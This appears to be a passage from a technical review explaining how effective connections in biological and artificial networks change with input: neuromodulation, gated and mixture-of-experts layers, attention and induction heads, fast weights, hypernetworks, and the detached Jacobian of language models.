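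These covariances measure functional connectivity, so a change in input from outside the recorded area could also have altered them. Dahmen and colleagues consider this less likely in motor cortex but can't strictly rule it out. Stimulating neurons one at a time gives more direct evidence. *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* reports that a neuron's influence on others, measured this way during a decision task, shifted with the evidence for each choice. A model with four excitatory and two inhibitory units reproduced the shifts with fixed synapses. It relied on a nonlinear response in the inhibitory units and on unequal synapses onto them.

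### Four graphs from six weights

A small artificial network makes it possible to list every effective graph. It uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. A ReLU's gain is therefore either 1 or 0. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two hidden units, P and Q, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output y is the sum of the hidden units' activities:

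P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = P + Q

For the input (2, 1), P is 3 and Q is 1, so y is 4. Both hidden units are active, and adding their input weights gives effective weights of (2, 0). The second input has no influence because its effect through P cancels its effect through Q. For the input (1, 2), P is 3, but Q's weighted input is −1, so Q outputs zero. With only P active, the effective weights are (1, 1) and y is 3. The second input now influences y as much as the first does, although no weight has changed.

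| Input | Active hidden units | Effective weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | P and Q | (2, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 2) | P | (1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, −2) | Q | (1, −1) | 3 |
| (−2, 1) | Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The effective weight matrix is W_out D W_in, where D is a diagonal matrix of the hidden units' gains. A layer of n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ settings of D. For 30 units, that is about a billion, although many of these may not occur for any actual input.

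Each set of effective weights is exact while the same hidden units stay active. At (2, 1), the second input can rise to 2 without affecting the output. At 3, Q switches off and the output becomes 5, whereas the effective weights (2, 0) would give 4. At (1, 2), setting the second input to zero should lower the output by 2, based on the effective weights, but the output falls by only 1, from 3 to 2, because Q becomes active. An edge in an input-conditioned graph therefore gives the effect of a small change in the input, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

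### Gates in feed-forward layers

Many current language models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU. A gate is a quantity computed in the network that multiplies a signal and so sets how much of it passes. SwiGLU computes both the gate and the signal from the same vector x:

y = W_out [swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The function swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between.

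A hidden unit whose gate depends only on x₂ and whose signal is x₁ computes y = swish(x₂) × x₁. The gate's value, swish(x₂), is the effective weight from x₁ to y. It is 2.86 when x₂ is 3 and −0.14 when x₂ is −3, so the same connection is much weaker in the second case and has the opposite sign.

x₂ also affects y through the gate. At the input (2, 3), a small rise in x₂ opens the gate further and raises y by about 2.2 times that amount. A graph that treats the gate as a constant omits this effect, as do methods that freeze the gates to obtain a linear map for one prompt. In the ReLU network, freezing the gains loses nothing for small changes, because each gain stays at 0 or 1 until a unit switches. But a SwiGLU gate varies smoothly with the input, so freezing it removes part of the derivative.

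Without the swish function, the layer becomes bilinear, and each output is a sum of products of two inputs:

y_o = Σ_i Σ_j B_oij x_i x_j

The array B has three indices and follows directly from the layer's fixed weights:

B_oij = Σ_k (W_out)_ok (W_gate)_ki (W_up)_kj

With the gates held at their current values, the effective weight from x_j to y_o is Σ_i B_oij x_i, so each input vector turns the fixed three-way array B into a different matrix. For example, if y = x₁x₂, B has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, but the effective weight of x₁ is 5 when x₂ is 5 and −1 when x₂ is −1.

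A bilinear layer therefore has a complete static description, but each entry links three units, like the entries of D in the nonlinear version of dynamic causal modelling. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full array B has about 69 billion entries, although a layer with 11,000 hidden units would need only about 135 million weights to generate them. No finite array of this kind describes SwiGLU exactly, because swish is not a polynomial.

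### Routers that select blocks of weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, gating applies to whole blocks of weights. Many such models replace a single feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and add a small router. For each token, the router multiplies the vector at that position by a fixed matrix to get a score for every expert. The model runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by the scores after normalisation:

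y = Σ_e p_e(x) E_e(x)

Here E_e(x) is the output of expert e, and p_e(x) is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert the router did not choose. Connections through those experts therefore have an effective strength of zero for that token, even though their weights are still stored in the model. With eight experts and two chosen per token, each layer has 28 possible pairs. Across 32 layers, that gives about 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of pairs, although a trained model may use only a small fraction of them.

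The router's choice can change abruptly. Suppose the scores of the second- and third-ranked experts are 1.02 and 1.00. A change in x that raises the lower score by 0.03 replaces one expert with the other, possibly changing millions of effective connections. Derivatives calculated just before the switch don't predict it, because they describe only the experts then in use. The ReLU network has the same kind of boundary, but crossing it switches one unit rather than a whole block.

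### Models with a separate modulator

In these feed-forward layers, the gate depends on the same vector as the signal. In models of neuromodulation, one part of the network usually sets the gains in another. Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, built a main network that chose actions from the current observation. A second network used past observations, actions and rewards to set the slope and offset of each unit's response in the main network. The number of extra parameters grows with the number of units, whereas it would grow with the number of connections if every weight were modulated separately.

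In their simplest task, an agent had to find a target whose displayed position was shifted by an unknown offset that changed from one episode to the next. The slopes varied little with the offset at the start of an episode, but as the agent gathered information, the slopes settled at values that depended on the offset. Some units' slopes were almost zero for certain offsets, which cut those units out of the network. Others changed sign between offsets, which reversed the effect of every route through those units. After training, the agents earned an average of 4,534 points per episode, compared with 4,679 for the best possible strategy.

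Capone and Falorsi (2024), in *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses*, used one network's activity in place of another's weights. The output is approximately Σ_k w_k z_k, as in an ordinary layer, but each "virtual weight" w_k is an activity that can change while the network runs. They trained the system on sine waves of five frequencies and tested it over a wider range. Prediction errors changed the virtual weights while every synapse stayed fixed, so the apparent learning in the small circuit that computes the output is ordinary activity in the larger network.

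### Scaling every synapse at once

In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues tested a much cruder form of modulation, in which a single number multiplies all the recurrent weights. Their networks had 200 units, 80 per cent of them excitatory. Without the modulator, a network had to output 1 after a stimulus and 0 when there was none. With the modulator, which halved every recurrent weight, it had to output 0 after a stimulus and −1 when there was none. After training under both conditions, the networks could produce both behaviours from one set of weights.

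One might expect halving every weight to make the same behaviour weaker, but scaling affects long routes more than short ones. A direct connection keeps half its strength, a route with two connections keeps a quarter, and a route with three keeps an eighth. Suppose a direct route contributes 1 to the output and a two-connection route contributes −1.5, for a total of −0.5. After halving, they contribute 0.5 and −0.375, and the total is positive. (This calculation holds the gains constant. In the actual networks, the gains change as well, because each unit now receives a different total input.)

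Modulating as few as 10 per cent of the units also worked. In a harder version of the task, Tsuda and colleagues assigned each of nine behaviours to a separate group of units. Multiplying a group's weights by 2.5 produced its behaviour. These results show that a network can be trained to store several behaviours in one weight matrix and that a simple signal can select among them, but not that scaling the weights of an arbitrary network would produce anything useful.

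The networks also produced sensible behaviour at modulation levels absent from their training. Tsuda and colleagues trained some to imitate the sugar sensitivity of fruit flies, using a factor of 1 for fed flies and 5 for flies starved for two days. At a factor of 3, the networks behaved much like flies starved for one day. But networks trained on the same task could differ widely in their sensitivity to modulation. Among 29 trained with a maximum factor of 9, the level that produced half the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5. Levels above those used in training sometimes produced inappropriate outputs.

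An added electrical current could also push a network towards its other behaviour if it was applied to the units that the modulator affected. Tsuda and colleagues found no significant correlation between networks' sensitivity to the current and their sensitivity to the modulator, although the two should have been correlated if current and modulator worked in the same way. An additive input can therefore change behaviour as a modulator does while taking the network's activity along a different path.

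Gain can also alter learning. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), a network computes its output with effective weights gw, but training adjusts the underlying weights w. The gain scales each update twice, once when training calculates the change to w and again when the network multiplies the new w by g. Doubling the gain therefore makes each step in the effective weights four times as large. Even a brief rise in gain could leave a lasting change in the static weight graph if the network is learning at the time.

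### Exciting neurons or scaling synapses

Additive input current can already change effective coupling, which raises the question of whether a network gains anything from multiplicative scaling of its weights. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (Vedovati and Ching, 2024) compared the two in recurrent networks that performed several memory tasks. Each network received a point on a circle as input, stored it through a delay, and then produced a response that depended on the context.

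In their excitability model, the context adds a constant input to each neuron. In their synaptic model, it multiplies the weight J_ij by a factor that, for context k, is

1 + α H_ik H_jk

The matrix H holds one number per neuron for each context, and α sets the overall strength of the modulation. If α is 1, the connection between two neurons doubles when both have values of 1 and is switched off when their values are 2 and −0.5. This modulation is low-rank, meaning that a few numbers per neuron determine the changes to all the connections. It uses as many modulation parameters as the excitability model.

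The synaptic model fitted more tasks into a network of a given size, and the excitability model could need up to six times as many neurons for the same number of tasks. Combining the two kinds of modulation increased capacity only modestly beyond that of the synaptic model, but made the networks much more robust to noise in the context signal. Vedovati and Ching trained 150 networks of each type with a noisy context signal, then increased the noise. Responses became more variable in networks with only one kind of modulation, but stayed about as variable as before in networks with both.

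The two kinds of modulation also change the network's activity differently. During the delay, the remembered positions form a ring in the space of possible activity patterns. Changing the context shifted the ring sideways in the excitability model and rotated it in the synaptic one. This is at least partly because, with no stimulus, zero activity is always a steady state of the synaptic model, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. An added input can move that steady state away from zero.

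Vedovati and Ching then taught networks a fifth context by training only the modulation parameters. The excitability model learned faster at first, and the synaptic model eventually did slightly better. With both kinds of modulation, networks learned the new context faster than an unmodulated network in which every weight could change. The networks could still do the earlier tasks in all three cases. These results come from one family of memory tasks, so the sixfold difference may not hold for others.

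### Rhythms that change with gain

Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks switch rhythm without a modulator, unlike the lobster's pyloric network under dopamine. The researchers trained 20 networks of 100 units each to oscillate in any of four frequency bands. A 0.1-second pulse indicated which band, and the network then had to sustain the rhythm for several seconds without further input.

Yamaguti and Nakamura examined one network in which largely the same units produced both the beta rhythm (14 to 29 hertz) and the gamma rhythm (30 to 50 hertz). Units had different average activities in the two rhythms, and the average gain was 0.79 in beta and 0.86 in gamma. They then calculated the effective couplings while holding the weights fixed and gradually moving the gains from their beta values to their gamma values. The frequency at which the network tended to oscillate rose continuously from the beta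 band into the gamma band. So in this network, a brief additive pulse can change the effective connections, and the change lasts because the new rhythm sustains itself.

The gain calculation comes from a single network, and others worked differently. When the 20 networks switched from the alpha rhythm (8 to 13 hertz) to beta, the individual units in 13 of them kept oscillating at alpha but out of step, so their oscillations cancelled out in the average output. In the other seven, the alpha oscillation itself weakened. Someone who observed only the average output could not tell which had happened.

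This variety is a problem for external modulation because the same dose may have different effects in networks that otherwise behave alike. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated 200 networks for four-legged walking whose ion-channel conductances varied up to fivefold. A controller that used feedback to adjust the modulation reliably switched the networks from a gallop to a trot without changing their connectivity.

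### Direction from a symmetric circuit

Effective connections can also change direction. Battaglia and colleagues modelled two or three cortical areas, each with thousands of neurons and strong inhibition that produced a rhythm of about 50 hertz. They made the connections between areas equally strong and fast in every direction, so the structural graph is perfectly symmetric and nothing in it distinguishes one area from another.

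When the connections between two areas were weak, one area's rhythm always led the other's, and which one led was random. Battaglia and colleagues measured influence with transfer entropy, a measure related to Granger causality, and found it significant only from the leading area to the lagging one. Two areas thus had two possible effective graphs, with opposite directions, and three areas had six.

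At an intermediate coupling strength, influence went in both directions but was stronger from the leading area to the lagging one. With strong coupling, the areas kept exchanging the lead, and the average influence was equal in all directions. The table shows how many effective graphs each symmetric circuit could produce.

| Coupling between areas | Effective connections | Graphs with two areas | Graphs with three areas |
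|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | One direction only | 2 | 6 |
| Intermediate | Both directions, one stronger | 2 | 6 |
| Strong | Equal in both directions | 1 | 1 |

The asymmetry probably arises because a rhythm makes neurons more excitable at some moments than at others. Signals from the leader reach the laggard in time to affect its next burst of activity, while signals from the laggard arrive longer before the leader's next burst and are less likely to affect it. The weights are equal in both directions, but the receiving neurons' gain differs when the signals arrive.

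A brief pulse could reverse the direction. Let Δφ be the lead of one area over the other, measured as a fraction of the cycle. For weakly coupled areas, it changes at a rate that depends only on its current value:

d(Δφ)/dt = Γ(Δφ)

The function Γ has two stable points, one for each choice of leader. A pulse shifts Δφ, and if the shift is large enough, the areas settle at the other stable point within a few cycles. The pulse's timing matters more than its strength, because at most points in the cycle even a fairly strong pulse barely shifts the rhythm and fails to switch the leader. Random input could also switch the leader, but typically only after a second or more.

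Battaglia and colleagues tested whether individual spikes carry information from one area to the other, which transfer entropy between the two rhythms does not show. They added strengthened one-to-one synapses in both directions between selected neurons in the two areas. With weak coupling, these synapses carried almost all the information in the sending neurons' spikes from the leading area to the lagging one, but in the opposite direction they did no better than ordinary connections. A well-timed pulse reversed the favored direction within one or two cycles without changing any synapse.

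Transfer entropy and the information test both rely on statistical dependence. The pulses changed which state the circuit was in, but did not measure how much one area affected the other. One could measure this by giving the leading and lagging areas equally effective small pulses, too weak to reverse the lead, and comparing how each pulse changed the area that did not receive it. This would be easy in a simulation, where the same run can be repeated with and without the pulse.

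A pulse can only select among the effective graphs available at a given coupling strength. Moving from one-way influence to equal influence in both directions requires a change in the coupling or the delays. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that neuromodulators could produce this change.

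## Attention as connections computed from the input

Attention changes the effective connections between token positions, so it determines which earlier words affect the current one. Gated feed-forward layers change effective connections only within a single position.

### One head, step by step

With x_i again standing for the residual stream at position i, the head's score for each available position j is

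s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

In practice, the model turns x_i into a short vector called a query and x_j into another called a key, and the score is their dot product. Softmax then converts the scores into attention:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The sum in the denominator runs over positions up to and including i, because the model can't draw on later tokens. The head then adds Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j to the stream, and the matrix that multiplies x_j in this sum is the edge from position j to position i:

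edge from j to i = A_ij W_OV

The weights fix what the attention head can send, and the input sets a single number that determines how much of it passes from position j to position i.

Suppose two source tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W_OV is the number 5. A query of (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the attention is 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for the first token and 0.12 for the second. Multiplying by W_OV gives edges of 4.40 and 0.60. A query of (0, 2) reverses the scores and swaps the edges. If the tokens hold the values 1 and −1, the head outputs 3.81 with the first query and −3.81 with the second, although neither source token has changed.

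Some errors in small models follow from this division of labour. Elhage and colleagues studied heads that raise the probability of a next word by attending from the current word to an earlier one. A head that helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". It copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, and that information raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they multiplied out the weights of one-layer models.

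Attention is never negative, so a single head can't reverse the sign of an edge, but a layer with several heads can. The layer's total edge from j to i is the sum of A_ij W_OV over its heads. If one head has an OV weight of 5 and another has −3, attention of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a total edge of 4.2, while attention of 0.1 and 0.9 gives −2.2. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has 12 heads. The edge between two positions is a 768 × 768 matrix, or 589,824 numbers, which the text changes only through 12 attention weights, one per head.

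The edge also leaves out part of a source token's influence. Changing x_j changes the token's key as well as what the head copies from it, so the attention weights change too. In the example with values of 1 and −1, a small rise in the first token's score raises the output by 1.05 times that rise, even though the token's value stays the same. A graph that holds attention fixed omits this effect, just as a graph with frozen gates omits the influence of a SwiGLU gate's input.

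### Competition between sources

Adding a third source token with a score of 3 leaves the first two scores at 2 and 0, but changes the attention to 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71 and the edges to 1.30, 0.18 and 3.53. The edge from the first token loses 70 per cent of its strength, although the first token, the query and the weights have not changed.

A token can suppress the others while adding nothing to the output itself. If the first two tokens each hold the value 1, the head outputs 5 before the third arrives. If the third holds the value 0, its arrival lowers the output to 1.47. This resembles inhibition, but it doesn't come from a negative weight.

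Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and adding 10 to all of them doesn't change its output. A high score therefore doesn't imply a strong edge, so in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella measure how much a head favours one token over the average of all the others.

Sources compete only with other sources for the same destination within the same head. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes the attention pattern as a matrix in which each row represents a destination and sums to 1. The columns don't have to sum to 1, so one source can have a strong edge to many later positions at once.

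Each row of attention values must add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when the text contains nothing useful to it. Elhage and colleagues found that heads often attend by default to a position where the vector they copy is small, such as a special token at the start of the text. The attention value can then be close to 1 even though the head copies very little. The researchers therefore multiplied each attention value by the length of the vector at the source to measure how much the head was moving.

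### One connection sets another

An attention head can affect a head in a later layer because both use the residual stream. In the simplest case, the later head copies what the earlier one wrote. The strength of the route is then the product of its two edges, as it is for a route through several neurons. If the earlier edge is 0.60 and the later one is 4.40, the route has a strength of 2.64. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, and the combined route behaves like another attention head.

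The earlier head can also change the later head's queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition), which changes the later head's attention pattern and therefore the strength of its edges.

Induction heads depend on K-composition. Given a text of the form A B … A, an induction head predicts B, whatever A and B are. The circuit works in two steps:

1. At B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous position and copies information about A into B's residual stream.
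2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by A". It therefore attends to B and copies it, which raises B's score as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two attention layers because B and the second A initially share no information. The first layer adds some information about A to B's representation, and the second layer can use that information to match the second A to B.

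Suppose the induction head's score for B is 4 times the earlier head's attention from B to the first A. There is one competing source, with a score of 0, and the OV weight is again 5.

| Earlier head's attention from B to the first A | Induction head's score for B | Induction head's attention to B | Edge from B to the second A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 4.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

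Removing the earlier head's edge halves the later head's edge. But a derivative taken in the top row predicts a fall of only 0.35, because softmax is almost flat when attention is close to 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that derivative-based methods could therefore miss the token that determined where an induction head attended.

They tested their account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The induction heads still found the earlier copy and attended to the token after it. After correcting a software bug, however, they found that the circuit in their two-layer model was slightly more complicated than they first thought, because two of the induction heads also relied on an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens.

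Larger models also rely on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the models need induction heads for this task, though the experiment doesn't test how an earlier head sets their attention.

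An induction head can attend to several earlier positions at once. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can give some attention to places where the preceding words match only partly, as well as to exact matches. As the attention weights grow, the circuit comes closer to counting only exact matches. In a graph of one prompt, the same mechanism could therefore appear as one strong edge or many weak ones.

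Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a clear case of Q-composition in GPT-2 small (*Talking Heads*, 2024). After "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". A "mover" head copies a name from earlier in the text, and several "inhibition" heads in earlier layers change its query so that it attends less to John.

They first tried to find these links from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a score for how strongly one head's output matrix feeds another's input matrix:

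‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. In GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored these separately. One or two components of each inhibition head scored clearly higher than the rest. Deleting the top component of a single head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent.

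In a more direct test on 200 prompts, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along the direction of one such component and varied the vector's size. Making the vector larger or smaller switched the mover head's attention from one name to the other. The signal specified whether to avoid the first or the second name, regardless of which name the text repeated. So one number in one head's output can determine which of two later edges is strong. The static weights help identify the heads that can do this, but the number normally depends on the text.

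A head may not be the best unit for such a graph. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used 100,000 features to approximate attention layers of an 18-layer model. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what moves. The equation for a head uses separate matrices for the two, but training can fit those matrices to each other. The results are preliminary, and Jermyn and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem to be why heads attend where they do.

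### Fast weights and linear attention

The idea of computing connections from the input predates the transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces it to Christoph von der Malsburg, who in 1981 defined a connection's effective strength as the product of a slow weight that is independent of context and a fast weight that changes with it. The edge A_ij W_OV has this form. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber introduced systems in which a slow network learns to change the weights of a fast network as the input arrives.

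In one version, the slow network turns each input into a key k, a value v and a query q. The fast network has a weight matrix W, which starts at zero:

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = W_t q_t

Writing out the sum gives y_t = Σ_j v_j (k_j · q_t). This is attention with raw scores in place of softmax, so a fast-weight network and this kind of attention layer produce the same output for every input. With the two keys from the earlier example and values of 5 and −5, the fast weights are (5, −5). A query of (2, 0) gives 10 whether we multiply it by these weights or add up each token's contribution.

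The equivalence does not hold for softmax attention. Doubling the query to (4, 0) doubles the fast network's output to 20 but raises the softmax head's output only from 3.81 to 4.82. If the softmax head multiplied the query by a fixed matrix, its output would also double.

Linear attention replaces exp(k · q) with φ(k) · φ(q), where φ is a function applied to the key and the query separately. Schlag and colleagues show that this too is exactly a fast-weight network, provided the network also keeps a running total of φ(k) to normalise its output. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Ba and colleagues showed the equivalence for unnormalised attention in 2016, and Katharopoulos and colleagues converted attention into a linear layer with fast weights in 2020.

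Linear attention differs from softmax attention, however. Some choices of φ approximate softmax, but they match it only with infinitely many random features, and Irie and Gershman (2025) report in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that these approximations don't work well in practice.

The two kinds of attention also store earlier tokens differently. A softmax layer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text, while a fast-weight network keeps one matrix of fixed size. If the fast-weight network's keys have 64 dimensions, at most 64 of them can be at right angles to each other. Once it stores more keys than that, retrieving one value also brings back parts of others.

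Adding to the matrix is also a poor way to correct it. Suppose a key of length 1 currently retrieves 5, and a new token pairs the same key with the value 1. Simple addition makes it retrieve 6. Schlag and colleagues instead used

W_t = W_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − v̄_t) k_tᵀ

where v̄_t is the value that the key retrieves at present, and the network computes β_t, between 0 and 1, from the input. With β_t = 1 the key now retrieves 1, and with β_t = 0.5 it retrieves 3. Later models change the matrix in related ways. In Irie and Gershman's comparison, Mamba2 shrinks the old matrix by a varying factor before each addition, and Gated DeltaNet combines such shrinking with the correction. In all these models, the connections at one moment depend on the whole text so far.

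Irie and Gershman also mention a 1943 argument by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that changing connections are unnecessary, because loops of fixed synapses could reproduce the effect of alterable ones.

### Hypernetworks and learned edges

A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network. *Hypernetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) describes two kinds. A static hypernetwork generates each layer's weights from a short list of learned numbers. In a classifier of handwritten digits, it generated 12,544 weights from four such numbers, and the classifier reached 99.24 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.28 per cent for ordinary training. These weights are the same for every image, so a static hypernetwork compresses a weight graph without making it depend on the input.

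A dynamic hypernetwork generates new weights for a recurrent network at each time step, using the current input and the network's previous state. Generating every weight took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues kept a fixed matrix and had the hypernetwork scale each of its rows. For a network of 1,000 units, the hypernetwork sets 1,000 scaling factors instead of generating a million recurrent weights. Every connection into a unit grows or shrinks by the same factor, much as in the models where a separate modulator sets each unit's gain.

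*Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary multi-head attention is also a hypernetwork. For each pair of positions, the layer sums its heads' fixed OV matrices, weighted by that pair's attention values. The resulting matrix is the total edge described earlier. The equivalence is exact with softmax because it only regroups a sum over heads and leaves the attention values unchanged. The fast-weight equivalence instead builds one matrix by summing over tokens, which works only if the query can be taken outside the sum.

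The rearrangement is exact, but that doesn't mean trained models make use of it, so Schug and colleagues trained transformers on logic problems built from a set of reusable terms and tested them on new combinations. For a token attending to itself, the list of attention values across heads formed clusters that matched the terms in the problem, and a simple classifier could identify the terms from the list. This suggests that the models reuse particular mixtures of heads for particular operations, although decoding a term from a mixture doesn't prove that the mixture computes it.

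As a further test, they modified linear attention by adding a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices and normalising attention across heads. When training left out more of the combinations, models with both changes performed better than unmodified ones, but models with only one change did not. No model, modified or not, could handle combinations of terms that were themselves new.

Other networks compute the connections between their own processing blocks. In *Dynamic Graph*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2020) connected each block of an image classifier to every later block. After each block, a small router computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every outgoing connection, and the network closes connections whose weights fall below a learned threshold. Each image therefore gets its own connection matrix. Replacing the fixed connections in several standard classifiers with computed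 ones improved accuracy while adding only a percent or two to the parameters and computation.

These routers compute each edge's weight with a separate sigmoid, an S-shaped function that doesn't depend on the other edges' scores, so all of a block's connections can be strong for one image and weak for another. If an edge weakens, the cause must lie in the block that sends along it or in something earlier that affected that block. In an attention head, softmax makes the edges compete, so the cause may be a different source token.

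## Building a linear graph for one prompt

Once a language model has processed a prompt, every gate, attention weight and normalisation factor has a definite value. A normalisation factor is the number by which a layer divides the residual stream to bring it to a standard size. If a researcher treats these values as constants, only fixed multiplications and additions remain. Each connection then has a definite weight, and the weighted connections form an input-conditioned graph. Elhage and colleagues used this approach on attention-only models, and later researchers extended it to complete language models.

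### Frozen gates and ordinary derivatives

Freezing a gate is different from taking a derivative, as a function with one input shows:

y = (2x)(3x)

In the product y = 2x × 3x = 6x², 2x can be treated as the gate and 3x as the signal. At x = 1, the gate is 2, the signal is 3 and y is 6. Holding the gate at 2 gives y = 2 × 3x = 6x, so the frozen-gate weight is 6. Multiplying this weight by the input gives 6, the actual output. The ordinary derivative of 6x² is 12x, which is 12 at x = 1, and multiplying it by the input gives 12, twice the actual output.

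The derivative predicts how y responds to a small change in x. If x rises from 1 to 1.01, y rises by about 0.12. The frozen weight predicts only half that rise, because it leaves out the gate opening further as the signal grows. But dividing the existing output among its sources requires contributions that add up to 6, and for that we need the frozen weight rather than the derivative.

The graph also depends on which factor is frozen. Suppose the gate and the signal have separate inputs, so that y = (2x₁)(3x₂), and both inputs are 1. Freezing the first factor assigns the whole output to x₂, and freezing the second assigns it all to x₁. Both graphs reproduce the output exactly. In a SwiGLU layer, researchers usually freeze the gate, which is a natural choice but not the only one.

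For some functions, the frozen weight and the derivative agree. If doubling the input always doubles the output, the derivative times the input equals the output. Transformers lack this property, but ReLU networks without constant offsets have it, so the ordinary derivative gives the effective weights of a network like the one with units P and Q.

### The detached Jacobian

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze every nonlinear step of several language models and computed the linear map that remained. He called this map the detached Jacobian, after a command that makes software treat a value as a constant when it calculates derivatives. The command must be applied to three kinds of operation, and it doesn't change the model's output.

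The first is normalisation. A layer that divides a vector by its root mean square turns (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4), because the root mean square is 5. With the 5 held constant, the layer multiplies each entry by 0.2. The ordinary Jacobian instead lets the root mean square vary with the input. Doubling the vector to (2, 14) also doubles the root mean square, so the output stays at (0.2, 1.4). The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input is therefore zero.

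In a SwiGLU layer, Golden held the gate swish(W_gate x) at its value for the prompt and let the signal W_up x vary. In the earlier example, y = swish(x₂) × x₁, freezing the gate at the input (2, 3) gives a weight of 2.86 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These weights reproduce the layer's output, 2.86 × 2 = 5.72. The ordinary derivatives are 2.86 for x₁ and about 2.18 for x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs and adding the results gives 12.2 rather than 5.72.

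For attention, he froze the softmax weights. Each head then sums A_ij W_OV x_j over j with A_ij constant, which is the sum of edges described earlier. Linear layers need no change if they don't add a constant to their output, and in many openly available models they don't.

With all three steps in place, the whole model reduces to

y = Σ_i J_i x_i

where x_i is the vector the model assigns to token i before the first layer, and y is the vector from which it predicts the next token. Each token has its own matrix J_i, but the matrix depends on the entire prompt. When Llama 3.2 3B generated a few tokens, for example, the matrix for the start-of-text token changed with every token added, although the token itself stayed the same.

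Golden tested the method on models from six families, the largest of which was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", he compared each model's output vector with the one the linear map produced. For the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the error was about one part in a million of the output's variation with 32-bit arithmetic, and about one part in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

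Such a small error shows that the frozen model computes the same result as the original, but not that the map explains the result. Many matrices turn a given input into a given output, including some unrelated to the model. The detached Jacobian is more informative because its entries add up routes through the model's own weights, with the gates and attention the model used.

### A few strong channels

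In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's vector has 3,072 entries, so each matrix J_i has about 9.4 million. Golden looked for structure in these matrices using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction, scales it by the channel's strength, and outputs the result along one direction. A few channels were much stronger than the rest, so the matrices had approximately low rank.

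He measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 10, 2 and 1 give 105/100 = 1.05, so the matrix acts almost as a single channel. The stable rank of the maps from the input to successive layers of Llama 3.2 3B fell steadily with depth.

The strongest channels were often related to the text. When Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" on the Marin prompt, the words closest to the channels' output directions included "most" and "one", and some input directions were close to "bridge" and "Marin". Others had no obvious connection to the prompt. A strong channel contributes little when the input has only a small component along the channel's input direction, so strength alone doesn't identify the channels that produced a prediction.

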